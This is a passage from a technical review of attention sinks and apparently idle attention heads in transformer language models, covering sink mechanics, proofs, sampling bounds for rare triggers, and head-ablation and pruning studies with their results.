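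A longer text shrinks only the second term. If a typical value has length 1 and the shared part has length 0.3, the average over 100 tokens has length 0.31, and more text cannot bring it below 0.3. A bias could cancel a shared part that is the same in every text, but not one that changes with the topic. If a sink with a value of zero takes 99 percent of the weight instead, the output has a length of about 0.003.

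Shrinking the query of a sink head would therefore turn the head on. If the sink scores 9 and 500 other tokens score 0, the sink gets 94 percent of the weight. Shrinking the query to a hundredth of its length lowers the sink's score to 0.09 and its share to 0.2 percent, so the head writes an average of the text.

To stay off, the head needs a query that points towards the sink's key and is long enough to produce a high score. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token's key is much shorter than other keys but still gets a high score because the queries point in a similar direction to it.

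Even attention could also be an off state if the value of BOS cancelled all the others. The simplified model of Guo and colleagues allows this. Let BOS have score $\alpha$ and value $\beta$, and let the $M$ other tokens have score 0 and values that add up to $S$. The output is

$$o=\frac{e^{\alpha}\beta+S}{e^{\alpha}+M}$$

which is zero if $\beta=-e^{-\alpha}S$. With $\alpha=0$, attention is perfectly even and BOS has to cancel the whole sum. But this works only because the simplified model assumes the same character counts in every text, and therefore the same $S$. In real text $S$ varies, whereas the value of BOS is fixed. A large $\alpha$ makes the variation harmless, since at $\alpha=10$ the required $\beta$ is only 0.005 percent of $S$. This may be why models trained on the task end up with a strong sink, although the simplified theory doesn't require one.

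### A proof that waiting requires a sink

In Ran-Milo's task, the model must write the mean of the tokens so far (excluding BOS) at a trigger and zero elsewhere. Each token has three entries that mark it as BOS, trigger or ordinary, followed by at least two entries of content, which are random for every token except BOS. Ran-Milo proves that a single softmax head can't produce the zeros by spreading its attention evenly. If the model's largest error $\eta$ at any position of any possible input is small enough, the head must give BOS at least $1-\epsilon$ of the weight at every position without a trigger, on all but a small fraction of inputs.

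The proof for positions before the trigger assumes the head has no such sink and derives a contradiction. $V$ is the OV matrix.

1. The first position can attend only to BOS and must write zero, so $Vx_{\text{BOS}}$ has length at most $\eta$.
2. In a text of BOS and two ordinary tokens, the output at the last position must also be nearly zero. From this it follows that the middle token's contribution, $a\,Vx$, has length at most $4\eta$. Adding more tokens can only lower the weight $a$, so the limit also holds in longer texts.
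3. If BOS often has less than $1-\epsilon$ of the weight, some ordinary token must often have at least a fixed weight $\gamma$. Its transformed vector $Vx$ then has length at most $4\eta/\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $\eta=0.001$, that is 0.04.
4. Because the content is random and continuous, the tokens with such short vectors include two, $z$ and $z'$, that differ by a fixed amount in one content entry and are otherwise identical.
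5. Place each of them between BOS and a trigger $t$. The correct outputs, $(z+t)/2$ and $(z'+t)/2$, differ by a fixed amount. But BOS and the middle token contribute almost nothing, so both actual outputs are nearly multiples of the single vector $Vt$. With two or more content entries to choose from, at least one doesn't line up with $Vt$, and the model can't reproduce a difference in that entry.

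A second argument covers positions after the trigger, where the head must also ignore the trigger itself.

The theorem uses a strict measure of error: the worst error on any text, including very short ones. A head that only had to be roughly quiet, and only late in long texts, could rely partly on values that cancel.

The theorem also assumes one head per layer. With two heads, both could attend evenly to the ordinary tokens and write opposite vectors that cancel, so neither would need a sink between triggers. At a trigger, one head would switch to BOS, leaving the other's average uncancelled. Removing either head would reveal such a pair, because nothing would cancel the other's output.

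For models with several layers, the proof gives a weaker guarantee that some layer has a sink at some position, and in a deep model even this requires extreme accuracy. If none of the $D$ layers has a sink, the second token gives itself at least $\epsilon$ of its attention in each layer, so at least $\epsilon^D$ of its content remains after the last layer. The limit on its transformed vector is then $2\eta/\epsilon^D$. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and 32 layers, that is $2\eta\times10^{32}$, which leads to a contradiction only if the error is far smaller than any real model achieves. The proof also leaves out MLPs and residual connections. When Ran-Milo trained a four-layer model with residual connections, many heads developed sinks, but at least one gave BOS almost no attention.

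Without softmax, the task needs no sink. ReLU attention replaces every negative score with zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one. Ran-Milo divides the results by the number of tokens so far, excluding BOS, and sets the score to

$$s_{ik}=t_i\,(t_k+r_k)$$

where $t$ is 1 for a trigger and $r$ is 1 for an ordinary token. At ordinary positions $t_i$ is zero, so every weight is zero and the head writes nothing. At the trigger, every token except BOS scores 1, so the head writes exactly their mean. ReLU models that he trained on 16-token texts also solved the task without sinks, and Guo and colleagues found the same on theirs.

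### Sinks also limit mixing

Barbero and colleagues give another reason for sinks, which doesn't depend on triggers. When heads attend to ordinary tokens, a change in one token spreads to others, which over many layers can push the model towards rank collapse. They call this over-mixing and bound how much token $i$ of the input can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert \le C^L\sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar a^{(\ell)}$$

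Here $C$ is a constant and $\bar a^{(\ell)}$ is the sum of all heads' attention weights for one step of the path, plus a term for the residual connection. Later tokens can't affect BOS, so no path from them runs through BOS, and attention to BOS adds nothing to the sum. A diffuse head, by contrast, adds a little weight to every path.

They changed "greatest" to "best" in a passage about Shakespeare, and the change affected Gemma 7B's vectors much more when they left out BOS. But leaving out BOS can damage a model in other ways. In a small model they had trained with BOS always as the first token, leaving it out raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

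Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in models that are larger or trained on longer texts. Small models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many, though their losses were similar. In Llama 3.1, 46 percent of heads gave BOS at least 80 percent of their attention on average at 8 billion parameters, compared with 73 percent of heads at 70 billion and 78 percent at 405 billion. That fits the prediction, but larger models may also have more specialised heads that most text doesn't need. These shares were measured on the first 64 tokens of each text, and Gu and colleagues found that such shares tend to fall as texts get longer.

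Over-mixing can explain why a model benefits from sinks, but we can't use it to tell whether a particular head is idle or waiting for a trigger. A head that always attends to its sink limits mixing just as well as one that attends elsewhere when a trigger appears.

### How a trigger moves attention off the sink

A trigger can raise another token's score above the sink's. If the sink scores 10 and 1,000 other tokens each score 0, the sink gets 96 percent of the weight. If one of those tokens matches the query and scores 12 instead, it gets 88 percent and the sink drops to 12 percent. The apostrophe head seems to work this way.

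Alternatively, the current token can lower the sink's score. If the sink has 95 percent of the weight and the other scores stay the same, lowering its score by 3 reduces its share to 49 percent.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found MLP neurons that control the sink's score. A neuron adds a fixed vector $w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, in proportion to its activation. Its effect on a later head's attention to BOS depends on

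$$h = w_{\text{out}}^\top W_Q^\top k_{\text{BOS}}$$

Activating the neuron turns the head's query towards BOS if $h$ is positive and away from it if $h$ is negative. In the version of GPT-2 Medium they studied, the median head writes a vector 19.4 times shorter when it attends to BOS than the average for other tokens, so a neuron that turns the query towards BOS can switch the head almost completely off.

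To test this, they chose a neuron in layer 4 with a high $h$ for head 5.0 and removed its contribution from that head's input only. The head's attention to BOS fell and its output grew. For a head like this, the trigger may be the absence of a signal, because the head becomes active when the neuron stops keeping the head's attention on BOS.

The balance between the two mechanisms may vary between models. Guo and colleagues found that in layer 24 of OLMo-7B, scores for the sink varied much less between queries than scores for other tokens. In such a layer, triggers probably work mainly by raising the scores of other tokens.

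### Do any diffuse heads wait for a trigger?

All the waiting heads described so far attend mostly to a sink until their trigger appears. It is hard to find a clear case of a head that attends evenly most of the time and focuses when a trigger appears. The closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who found that attention entropy varies within and between texts, but they did not link the drops to particular triggers. Entropy can also drop because attention has moved to a sink, in which case the head has become less active.

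Some heads that seem to spread their attention evenly while waiting for a trigger attend mostly to BOS instead. GPT-2 small's head 5.1 does this on ordinary text in Li's measurements, although its nearly uniform positional kernel might suggest that it averages the text until a repeat appears. In Ran-Milo's task, even attention is the active state, so a diffuse row in an attention map may show a head responding to its trigger.

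There is therefore good evidence that many sink heads wait for triggers, but little direct evidence that diffuse heads do. A convincing example would be a head that spreads its attention evenly at most positions but concentrates it at an identifiable kind of token, and matters more to the model's predictions there. Such a head would still write an average of the text while waiting for a trigger.

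### How many texts would rule out a trigger?

One active example is enough to show that a head isn't always off, but no number of quiet examples can prove that it is. If a head is active in a fraction $p$ of contexts, the chance that it stays quiet in $N$ independent ones is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the data leave plausible, with 95 percent confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

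The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

| Quiet contexts | Highest plausible trigger rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

A head that stays quiet in 1,000 contexts could therefore still be active in 1 in 334. If its trigger occurs once in 10,000 contexts, the experiment will miss it nine times out of ten.

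A trigger that rare can still matter in training. If it occurs once in 10,000 tokens, it appears 100 million times in a trillion tokens of training data. But if the head lowers the loss by 2 nats each time, removing it would raise the average loss by only 0.0002 nats, which a test on ordinary text could easily miss.

Contexts from the same text are also not fully independent. Oskin's census covers 102,400 positions, but they come from 100 passages in four novels. If a trigger depends on the subject of a passage, $N$ is closer to 100, and a head that was quiet throughout could still be active in up to 3 percent of passages. If it depends on the book, $N$ is 4, and the head could be active in up to 53 percent of books. If the trigger is computer code, the novels provide no evidence, because the bound applies only to the kind of text sampled.

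Testing a head on inputs designed to activate it can be far more efficient than using randomly chosen text. Li's repeated random tokens activated induction heads that mostly attend to BOS in ordinary text. In *HeadVis*, Luger and colleagues suspected that a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attends to items that don't belong with the current one. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, with one city actually in another country. In 98 percent of them, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. But this method depends on having the right hypothesis, and the head's attention on ordinary text had given only a vague hint of this one.

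Looking at the inputs that activate a head most strongly doesn't solve the problem either. Earlier research had found that another head in the same model helps select answers to multiple-choice questions. When Luger and colleagues examined the examples that activated it most strongly in a broad collection of text, none was a multiple-choice question. They now think the head has a more general role in repeating relevant content from the context.

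### Heads with several jobs

Finding one trigger for a head doesn't rule out others, as the line-break head in Claude Haiku 3.5 showed. A head's known job can also have unexpected limits. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a prompt, the head they studied strongly connected the two pieces of the year only for years from 1000 to 1986. They had not found this limit in their earlier analysis of individual examples.

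Most heads in GPT-2 small seem to have several jobs. A manual review of all 144 heads covered the ten learned features (directions that stand for recognisable patterns) most closely tied to each head's output. All ten seemed related in only 14 heads, so more than 90 percent of heads appear to have at least two jobs. Head 10.2, for example, copies numbers from earlier in the text and also completes web addresses, and removing it made predictions worse on both tasks. The 14 remaining heads may also have more than one job, because ten features are too few to rule that out.

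Each job has its own trigger rate, so the sampling bound applies to each separately. Suppose a head has three jobs that arise in 1 percent, 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent of contexts. A sample of 1,000 contexts is almost certain to include the first, has a 63 percent chance of including the second, and a 10 percent chance of including the third. A researcher who relies on this sample will probably name the head after its most common job and count it as dormant everywhere else.

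## What happens when heads that look idle are removed?

In 2019, two groups found that machine translation models work almost as well without many of their attention heads. Voita, Talbot and colleagues, in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used random gates to learn which heads to drop. Michel, Levy and Neubig, in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, ranked heads by how strongly the loss responds to a gate $m_h$ on each head's output, where 1 is normal and 0 removes the head. Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, write this score as

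$$I_h=\mathbb E\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_h}\right| = \mathbb E\left|\sum_i g_i\cdot o_i\right|$$

where $o_i$ is the head's output at position $i$ and $g_i$ the gradient of the loss with respect to it. The score is zero for a no-op, but also for a head with a large output if small changes to it don't affect the loss.

Removing heads one at a time can make every head in a model look idle. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) reports that removing any single head did not significantly change the quality of a model's summaries, even when the head had a recognisable function. Several heads in that model had similar attention patterns, so the remaining heads may have compensated for the missing one.

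### Choosing heads afresh for every question

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues removed many heads at once from 14 models in the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families. They compared six signs of inactivity: high attention to the first token, low attention entropy, a short value vector at the first token, short value vectors on average, a short output at the last token, and short outputs on average. They also tested a version of each measure divided by its layer average, for a total of 12 measures. For each benchmark question, they computed the scores, set the output of every head whose score passed a threshold to zero, and recorded the model's answer.

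The table shows the average share of heads that could be zeroed while keeping accuracy within 1 percent of the original. MMLU tests general knowledge, WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, and PIQA tests physical common sense.

| Benchmark | Chosen by attention to the first token | Chosen by the best other measure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.6% | 12.2% |
| WinoGrande | 6.9% | 14.5% |
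| PIQA | 10.0% | 21.4% |

The comparison favours the second column, which takes the best of 11 measures for each model, while the first column always uses the same one. But most of the gap seems to remain when the second column is also limited to one measure. For three of the models, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report MMLU results using only a head's average output length relative to its layer. With this measure they could zero 8.6 percent of heads on average, compared with 2.6 percent using attention to the first token. Relative output length was the best measure on MMLU for eight of the 14 models and among the top three for 13.

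Selecting heads by their attention to the first token worked especially badly in OLMo 2, which also uses a later token as a sink. Selecting 15 percent of the heads in one OLMo 2 model on MMLU required lowering the threshold to 7.7 percent of a head's attention. A selected head could then put most of its attention on ordinary tokens, so this was hardly a test of sink heads.

The output threshold wasn't strict either. For the same model and the same share of heads, it was 46 percent of the layer's average output length, and accuracy stayed within 1 percent of the original when the researchers zeroed 19.5 percent of the heads. Some of these heads therefore wrote vectors of moderate length, so they weren't no-ops, but their output made little difference to the answers.

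The set of zeroed heads changes with each question, so the 12.2 percent figure could arise even if every head were inactive on about an eighth of the questions and essential on the rest. The benchmarks also require only one prediction per question. In a longer answer, wrongly zeroing one head can spoil everything that follows.

The researchers considered using high entropy as another sign of inactivity but left it out because diffuse heads are usually in early layers, which tend to matter. Their output measures could still classify a diffuse head as inactive if its values cancel out. But the results don't separate such heads from the others, so the study doesn't test whether diffuse heads are idle.

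### Sink heads with opposite effects

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, zeroed heads one at a time in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a head with high average attention to BOS hardly changed the model's MMLU accuracy. Removing a head with less attention to BOS had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy. These heads with less attention to BOS mattered most in Gemma, which has only 272 heads, while the other two models each have more than 1,000.

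They then removed the strongest sink heads together, leaving the first and last layers intact. These are the scores before and after, at a pruning ratio of 12.5 percent:

| Model | MMLU | Arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | Writing code (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 59.7 → 59.4 | 39.2 → 26.3 | 34.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.1 → 69.0 | 86.1 → 31.7 | 75.0 → 54.3 |

Qwen3-4B lost almost two thirds of its score on arithmetic problems when the heads were removed. Two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, lost only about five points on those problems. Judged by MMLU alone, the removed heads would seem idle.

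The results probably differ between tests for two reasons. Sok and colleagues measured attention to BOS on MMLU questions, so they may have removed heads that are dormant on those questions but active in arithmetic. A worked solution also takes many steps, and a small error at one step can ruin the rest. Testing the same heads on single predictions within worked solutions would help distinguish these explanations.

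Sink heads in a model that processes video and sound gave more mixed results. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, removed heads one by one from Qwen2.5-Omni. Their benchmark has two parts: one tests whether sound misleads the model about what is in the video, and the other tests the reverse. They list six heads:

| Head | Attention to sink | Change when sound may mislead | Change when video may mislead |
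|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 3 | 0.76 | +0.88% | +0.48% |
| Layer 18, head 12 | 0.66 | +0.26% | +0.87% |
| Layer 11, head 6 | 0.70 | +0.62% | +0.09% |
| Layer 24, head 10 | 0.78 | −3.43% | −0.48% |
| Layer 16, head 14 | 0.88 | −2.55% | −0.13% |
| Layer 14, head 12 | 0.75 | −1.32% | −0.44% |

The paper's overall figures for these heads, from +1.36 to −3.91 percent, are the sums of the two changes, so the average change per part is half as large. The six heads illustrate the contrast and are not a random sample. The biggest changes in any sweep are also partly due to chance. Still, the head with the strongest sink is one of the three the model needed.

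The two studies are easier to reconcile if we consider that heads with the same average attention to the sink can behave differently. A head that gives the sink 75 percent of its attention on average might do so at every position. If the sink's value is zero, the head then writes a quarter of the average it would write without the sink. Another head might give the sink all its attention at three quarters of the positions and none at the rest, where it is fully active. Neither head is idle, and whether removing it hurts performance depends on the benchmark.

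Yoo and colleagues explain their results differently, arguing that the sink's value, though short, acts as a bias that the model uses. As evidence, they report that setting the largest entry of the sink's key to zero removed most of the attention to the sink and lowered accuracy on one video benchmark from 54.1 to 48.6 percent. But this change also moved the heads' attention to other tokens, which can do more harm than deleting the heads' output, as in Oskin's experiment. Replacing each head's output with its average would better test whether the value acts as a bias.

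Removing heads can also improve a model when the heads are chosen by a criterion other than attention sinks. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) studied the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and found that removing certain single heads raised the model's image–text retrieval score by up to 1.2 percent. Removing all of these heads together raised it further. Because these heads lowered the score, they were not idle, and they may be useful for other tasks.

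Heads with concentrated attention are not always important either. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines TabPFN-2.5, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. On a simple multiplication task, two heads in the first layer had the same low normalised entropy of 0.22. Removing one shifted the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, the largest effect of any head in the model, while removing the other had almost no effect.

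In most layers, two TabPFN heads attend more broadly than the others. Removing them had the largest effects in later layers, at about 0.015 standard deviations for each head. On a second task the effects were 0.023 and 0.035, so these heads were not quite idle. Their attention was also not very diffuse, because the first task has only four positions to attend to, and a normalised entropy of 0.6 there is equivalent to attending evenly to 2.3 of them. Gupta and colleagues don't state whether they replaced the heads' outputs with zero or with an average, which makes the small effects harder to interpret.

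### Reviving heads instead of removing them

In the BLOOM study from the first section, Schallon argues that sink heads, which give most of their attention to the first token, are wasted capacity and that retraining can make them useful. They make up 31 to 44 percent of the heads in four BLOOM models. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, he replaced their query, key and value weights with random numbers, set their output weights to zero and trained only those heads. After two rounds, he classed 379 of the model's 384 heads as healthy, up from 242. Training the sink heads for 15 epochs without randomising their weights made none of them healthy.

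Schallon blames the collapse on ALiBi's distance penalties. He states that the collapsed heads, mostly numbers 9 to 15 in each layer, have the steepest penalties, but his own table of slopes contradicts this:

| Head | Slope | Penalty at a distance of 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7071 | 70.71 |
| 8 | 0.0442 | 4.42 |
| 15 | 0.0039 | 0.39 |

Head 15 has a slope of $2^{-8}$, the mildest in the layer. His explanation also treats the first token as free of any penalty, but for a token late in the text, the first token is the most distant and has the largest penalty. The slopes suggest a simpler account, that the heads with mild slopes are the ones that can reach a distant sink. From 100 tokens away, head 0 could attend to BOS only if the content score for BOS were about 71 higher than the current token's, while head 15 needs a difference of only 0.39. The heads with mild slopes are also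 the ones that would attend almost evenly if their content scores were zero.

The repair did not clearly improve the model. On 12 held-out prompts, perplexity worsened from 21.5 to 28.8. A version whose revived heads were trained on C4, a collection of web text, did better than the original on other C4 text, with a perplexity of 29.3 compared with 32.4. But the original had no extra training on C4, so that training alone could explain the gain.

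Schallon counts a head as "healthy" if it gives no more than half its attention to the first token, which is a property of the attention map. He did not remove the revived heads again to test whether the model had come to depend on them. He calls the original heads dormant rather than redundant because they could learn a new function, not because they were waiting for a trigger, so they may still have been idle in the finished model.

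### Removing diffuse heads

Removing a head can itself create a diffuse attention map, because a head whose weights are all zero attends evenly. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measured this after pruning whole heads by the size of their weights. At 70 percent sparsity, average attention entropy rose from 2.0 to 3.6 nats, and attention to the first token fell from 42 to 10 percent. Anyone surveying the pruned model would find many diffuse heads, and all of them would certainly be idle.

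Few studies have directly tested heads that became diffuse in training. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, by Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), comes closest. (This is not the Li group that studied topic structure.) They trained language models with 144 heads and 124 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens. Halfway through training, they selected the heads whose attention patterns varied least between texts. They either removed those heads or fixed each one's attention at its average pattern, then continued training. As in PAPA, a head with fixed attention can still pass on an average of the current text.

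The 36 heads with the least variation spread their attention broadly, with a normalised entropy of 0.84, compared with 0.68 for other heads in the same layers. For a token about 3,000 positions into a text, 0.84 corresponds to even attention to about 800 tokens. These heads put only 0.02 percent of their attention on the first token, so they were not sink heads. But they were only moderately diffuse, because they put 19 percent on the most recent 64 tokens, about nine times as much as uniform attention would.

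For the same amount of training text, fixing these heads' attention did less harm than removing them. When the researchers changed half of the model's heads, fixing the attention of the least variable heads raised perplexity by 2.5 percent, while removing the same heads raised it by 3.0 percent. Fixing the attention of randomly chosen heads raised it by 3.6 percent. The difference between fixing and removing the heads suggests that the model uses the averages, though the difference is small and the removed half includes heads that are less diffuse than the original 36.

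A retrieval test supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues trained several versions of the model to recall eight pairs of items, then tested them on 64 pairs. The version with a quarter of its heads fixed was right 54 percent of the time, while the ordinary model and two pruned versions scored between 26 and 29 percent. Fixing the attention of these heads evidently didn't stop the model from retrieving particular items, and may have helped.

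Diffuse heads are not necessarily the most important ones. Removing heads makes training faster, and with equal training time the pruned model reached lower perplexity than the model with fixed attention. In the 124-million-parameter models, removing heads chosen by their effect on the loss also gave better results than fixing the attention of the least variable heads.

Some pruning methods are based on the assumption that diffuse heads are more expendable. Choi and colleagues combine the 2019 importance score with attention entropy, so their method removes the more diffuse of two equally important heads first. With half of BERT's heads removed, the average score on eight language tasks was 81.4 with the combined method and 79.5 with importance alone. Choi and colleagues tuned the balance between the two measures for each task, which gives the combined method an advantage.

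Choi and colleagues also tested removing heads by entropy alone. They say they removed the most concentrated heads first, and with 30 percent of heads gone this scored 73.6, compared with 79.6 for random removal. That would mean diffuse heads are safer to remove. But their measure is "attention deficit", defined as one minus normalised entropy. If the software removed heads with the lowest deficit first, it removed the diffuse ones, and the result would mean concentrated heads are safer to remove.

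Ranking heads by entropy can also misjudge heads that attend mostly to a sink token, such as BOS. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) keeps the heads with the lowest entropy and zeroes the rest, on the assumption that focused attention is more informative. A head with all its attention on BOS has zero entropy, so this rule would keep it even if it adds nothing to the residual stream.

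### Zero or average?

When researchers remove a head, the result depends on what they put in its place. Let $b$ be the head's average output over many texts and $u_i$ the part that varies, so that $o_i=b+u_i$. The average squared length of the output is then

$$\mathbb E\lVert o_i\rVert^2=\lVert b\rVert^2+\mathbb E\lVert u_i\rVert^2$$

Zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its variation across inputs, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Only zero ablation can therefore reveal a constant bias. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) accordingly treats a large performance drop after zero ablation only as evidence that a model depends on the heads being present, not as a measure of what they compute.

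The result of mean ablation also depends on which prompts are used to compute the average. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) averages over the test prompts in one version and over separate control prompts in another, and notes that the two versions measure different things. The choice is critical for a head that averages its context. If researchers compute its mean output on legal contracts and then test it on the same kind of text, the replacement still gives later layers the information that the text is legal. The head may look idle even though the model relies on that information. An average over many kinds of text removes the legal information.

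The same applies to position. A separate average for each position preserves the $1/t$ signal that a uniform head can provide, while a single average across all positions removes it.

### Forcing attention to be even

A more specific test of averaging is to leave a head's values alone and make its attention exactly uniform. For a diffuse head, this should change the output very little. If its scores span a range of $D$, the weights change by at most $2\tanh(D/4)$ in total, so the new output $\hat o_i$ satisfies

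$$\lVert \hat o_i-o_i\rVert \;\le\; 2\tanh(D/4)\,\max_j\lVert W_Ov_j\rVert$$

For the tiny-query head described earlier, with $D=0.25$, the output changes by at most 12.5 percent of the length of the longest transformed value, but a no-op sink head would start writing an average of ordinary tokens.

To show that a head supplies a useful average, researchers need to find that making its attention uniform does no harm but removing its output does. The first result isn't enough by itself. *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024) gives an example from a model that learns to fill in missing entries of a matrix. Early in training, making every head's attention uniform left the error on missing entries at 0.2236. The model was only copying its input at that stage, so it didn't matter where the heads attended.

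*Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)* (2019) made attention uniform in one layer of BERT at a time and used the model's vectors to predict recordings of brain activity. Predictions from most deep layers got worse, but those from shallow layers improved for contexts of up to 25 words. The experiment also replaced the value matrices, so the change in attention may not be the only cause.

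A gentler alternative is to replace a head's attention with its average pattern, as Hassid and colleagues did. For a head that is close to uniform, this is nearly the same as substituting uniform attention. The two replacements can also agree in other cases. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found the same result with both in models trained on a synthetic task. Changing one head at a time generally had weaker effects than changing all of them.

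### Backup heads

A model may lose nothing when one head goes because another takes over. Interpretability researchers call the second one a backup head. To detect such a pair, they can compare the loss $L_0$ of the intact model with the loss after removing head A, head B or both:

$$\Delta_{AB}=(L_{AB}-L_0)-(L_A-L_0)-(L_B-L_0)$$

Suppose the intact model's loss is 3.00, and it stays at 3.00 when either head is removed alone but rises to 3.20 when both are removed. Each head looks idle by itself, but $\Delta_{AB}$ is 0.20, so at least one of them must be present to keep the loss at 3.00.

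Li and colleagues fixed heads' attention patterns rather than deleting the heads, but their experiments show how much testing heads one at a time can underestimate the effect of removing them together. Fixing one of the 36 least variable heads raised perplexity by 0.058 percent on average, which would add up to about 2 percent across all 36. Fixing all 36 at once raised it by 5.1 percent. This may be because backup heads compensate when only one head is fixed, or because later layers can tolerate a small disturbance but not a large one.

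Removing heads also changes how the others behave. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) found that the remaining heads attended less sharply after pruning, and suggests that this is because later layers receive altered vectors. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) blocks part of this effect by recording every head's attention in the intact model, then forcing the remaining heads to keep that attention when others are removed. A backup head then can't take over by attending to a different token, though it can still receive different values. Ordinary removal gave similar results in that study, so changes in attention don't seem to have hidden much of the loss from removing heads.

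A backup head may look idle. If it becomes active only when another head is missing, ordinary text will not trigger it, and researchers will find its function only by removing the other head.

Training after removal can also hide the damage. In the experiment with 36 fixed heads, the initial 5.1 percent increase in perplexity had shrunk to 0.7 percent by the end of training. When Li and colleagues instead fixed a quarter of the heads at the end of training, so the model had no time to adapt, perplexity rose by 8.2 percent. To find out whether a finished model uses a head, researchers should measure the damage before any retraining.

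### The result each reading predicts

The predictions below assume that no backup head takes over, that the mean is computed over many kinds of text, and that the test data contain enough triggers. Random samples often contain too few.

| Reading | Zero ablation on ordinary text | Zero ablation on text with the trigger | Mean ablation | Exactly uniform attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect if all its values are tiny; harm if it relies on a sink |
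| Waiting for a trigger | No effect | Harm at the trigger | Harm mainly at the trigger | Harm at the trigger if it must select a token; harm elsewhere if it waits on a sink |
| Averaging the context | Slight harm on most texts | Same as on ordinary text | Slight harm on most texts | Little or no effect |
| Constant bias | Harm on most texts | Same as on ordinary text | No effect | Harm if the bias comes from a sink |
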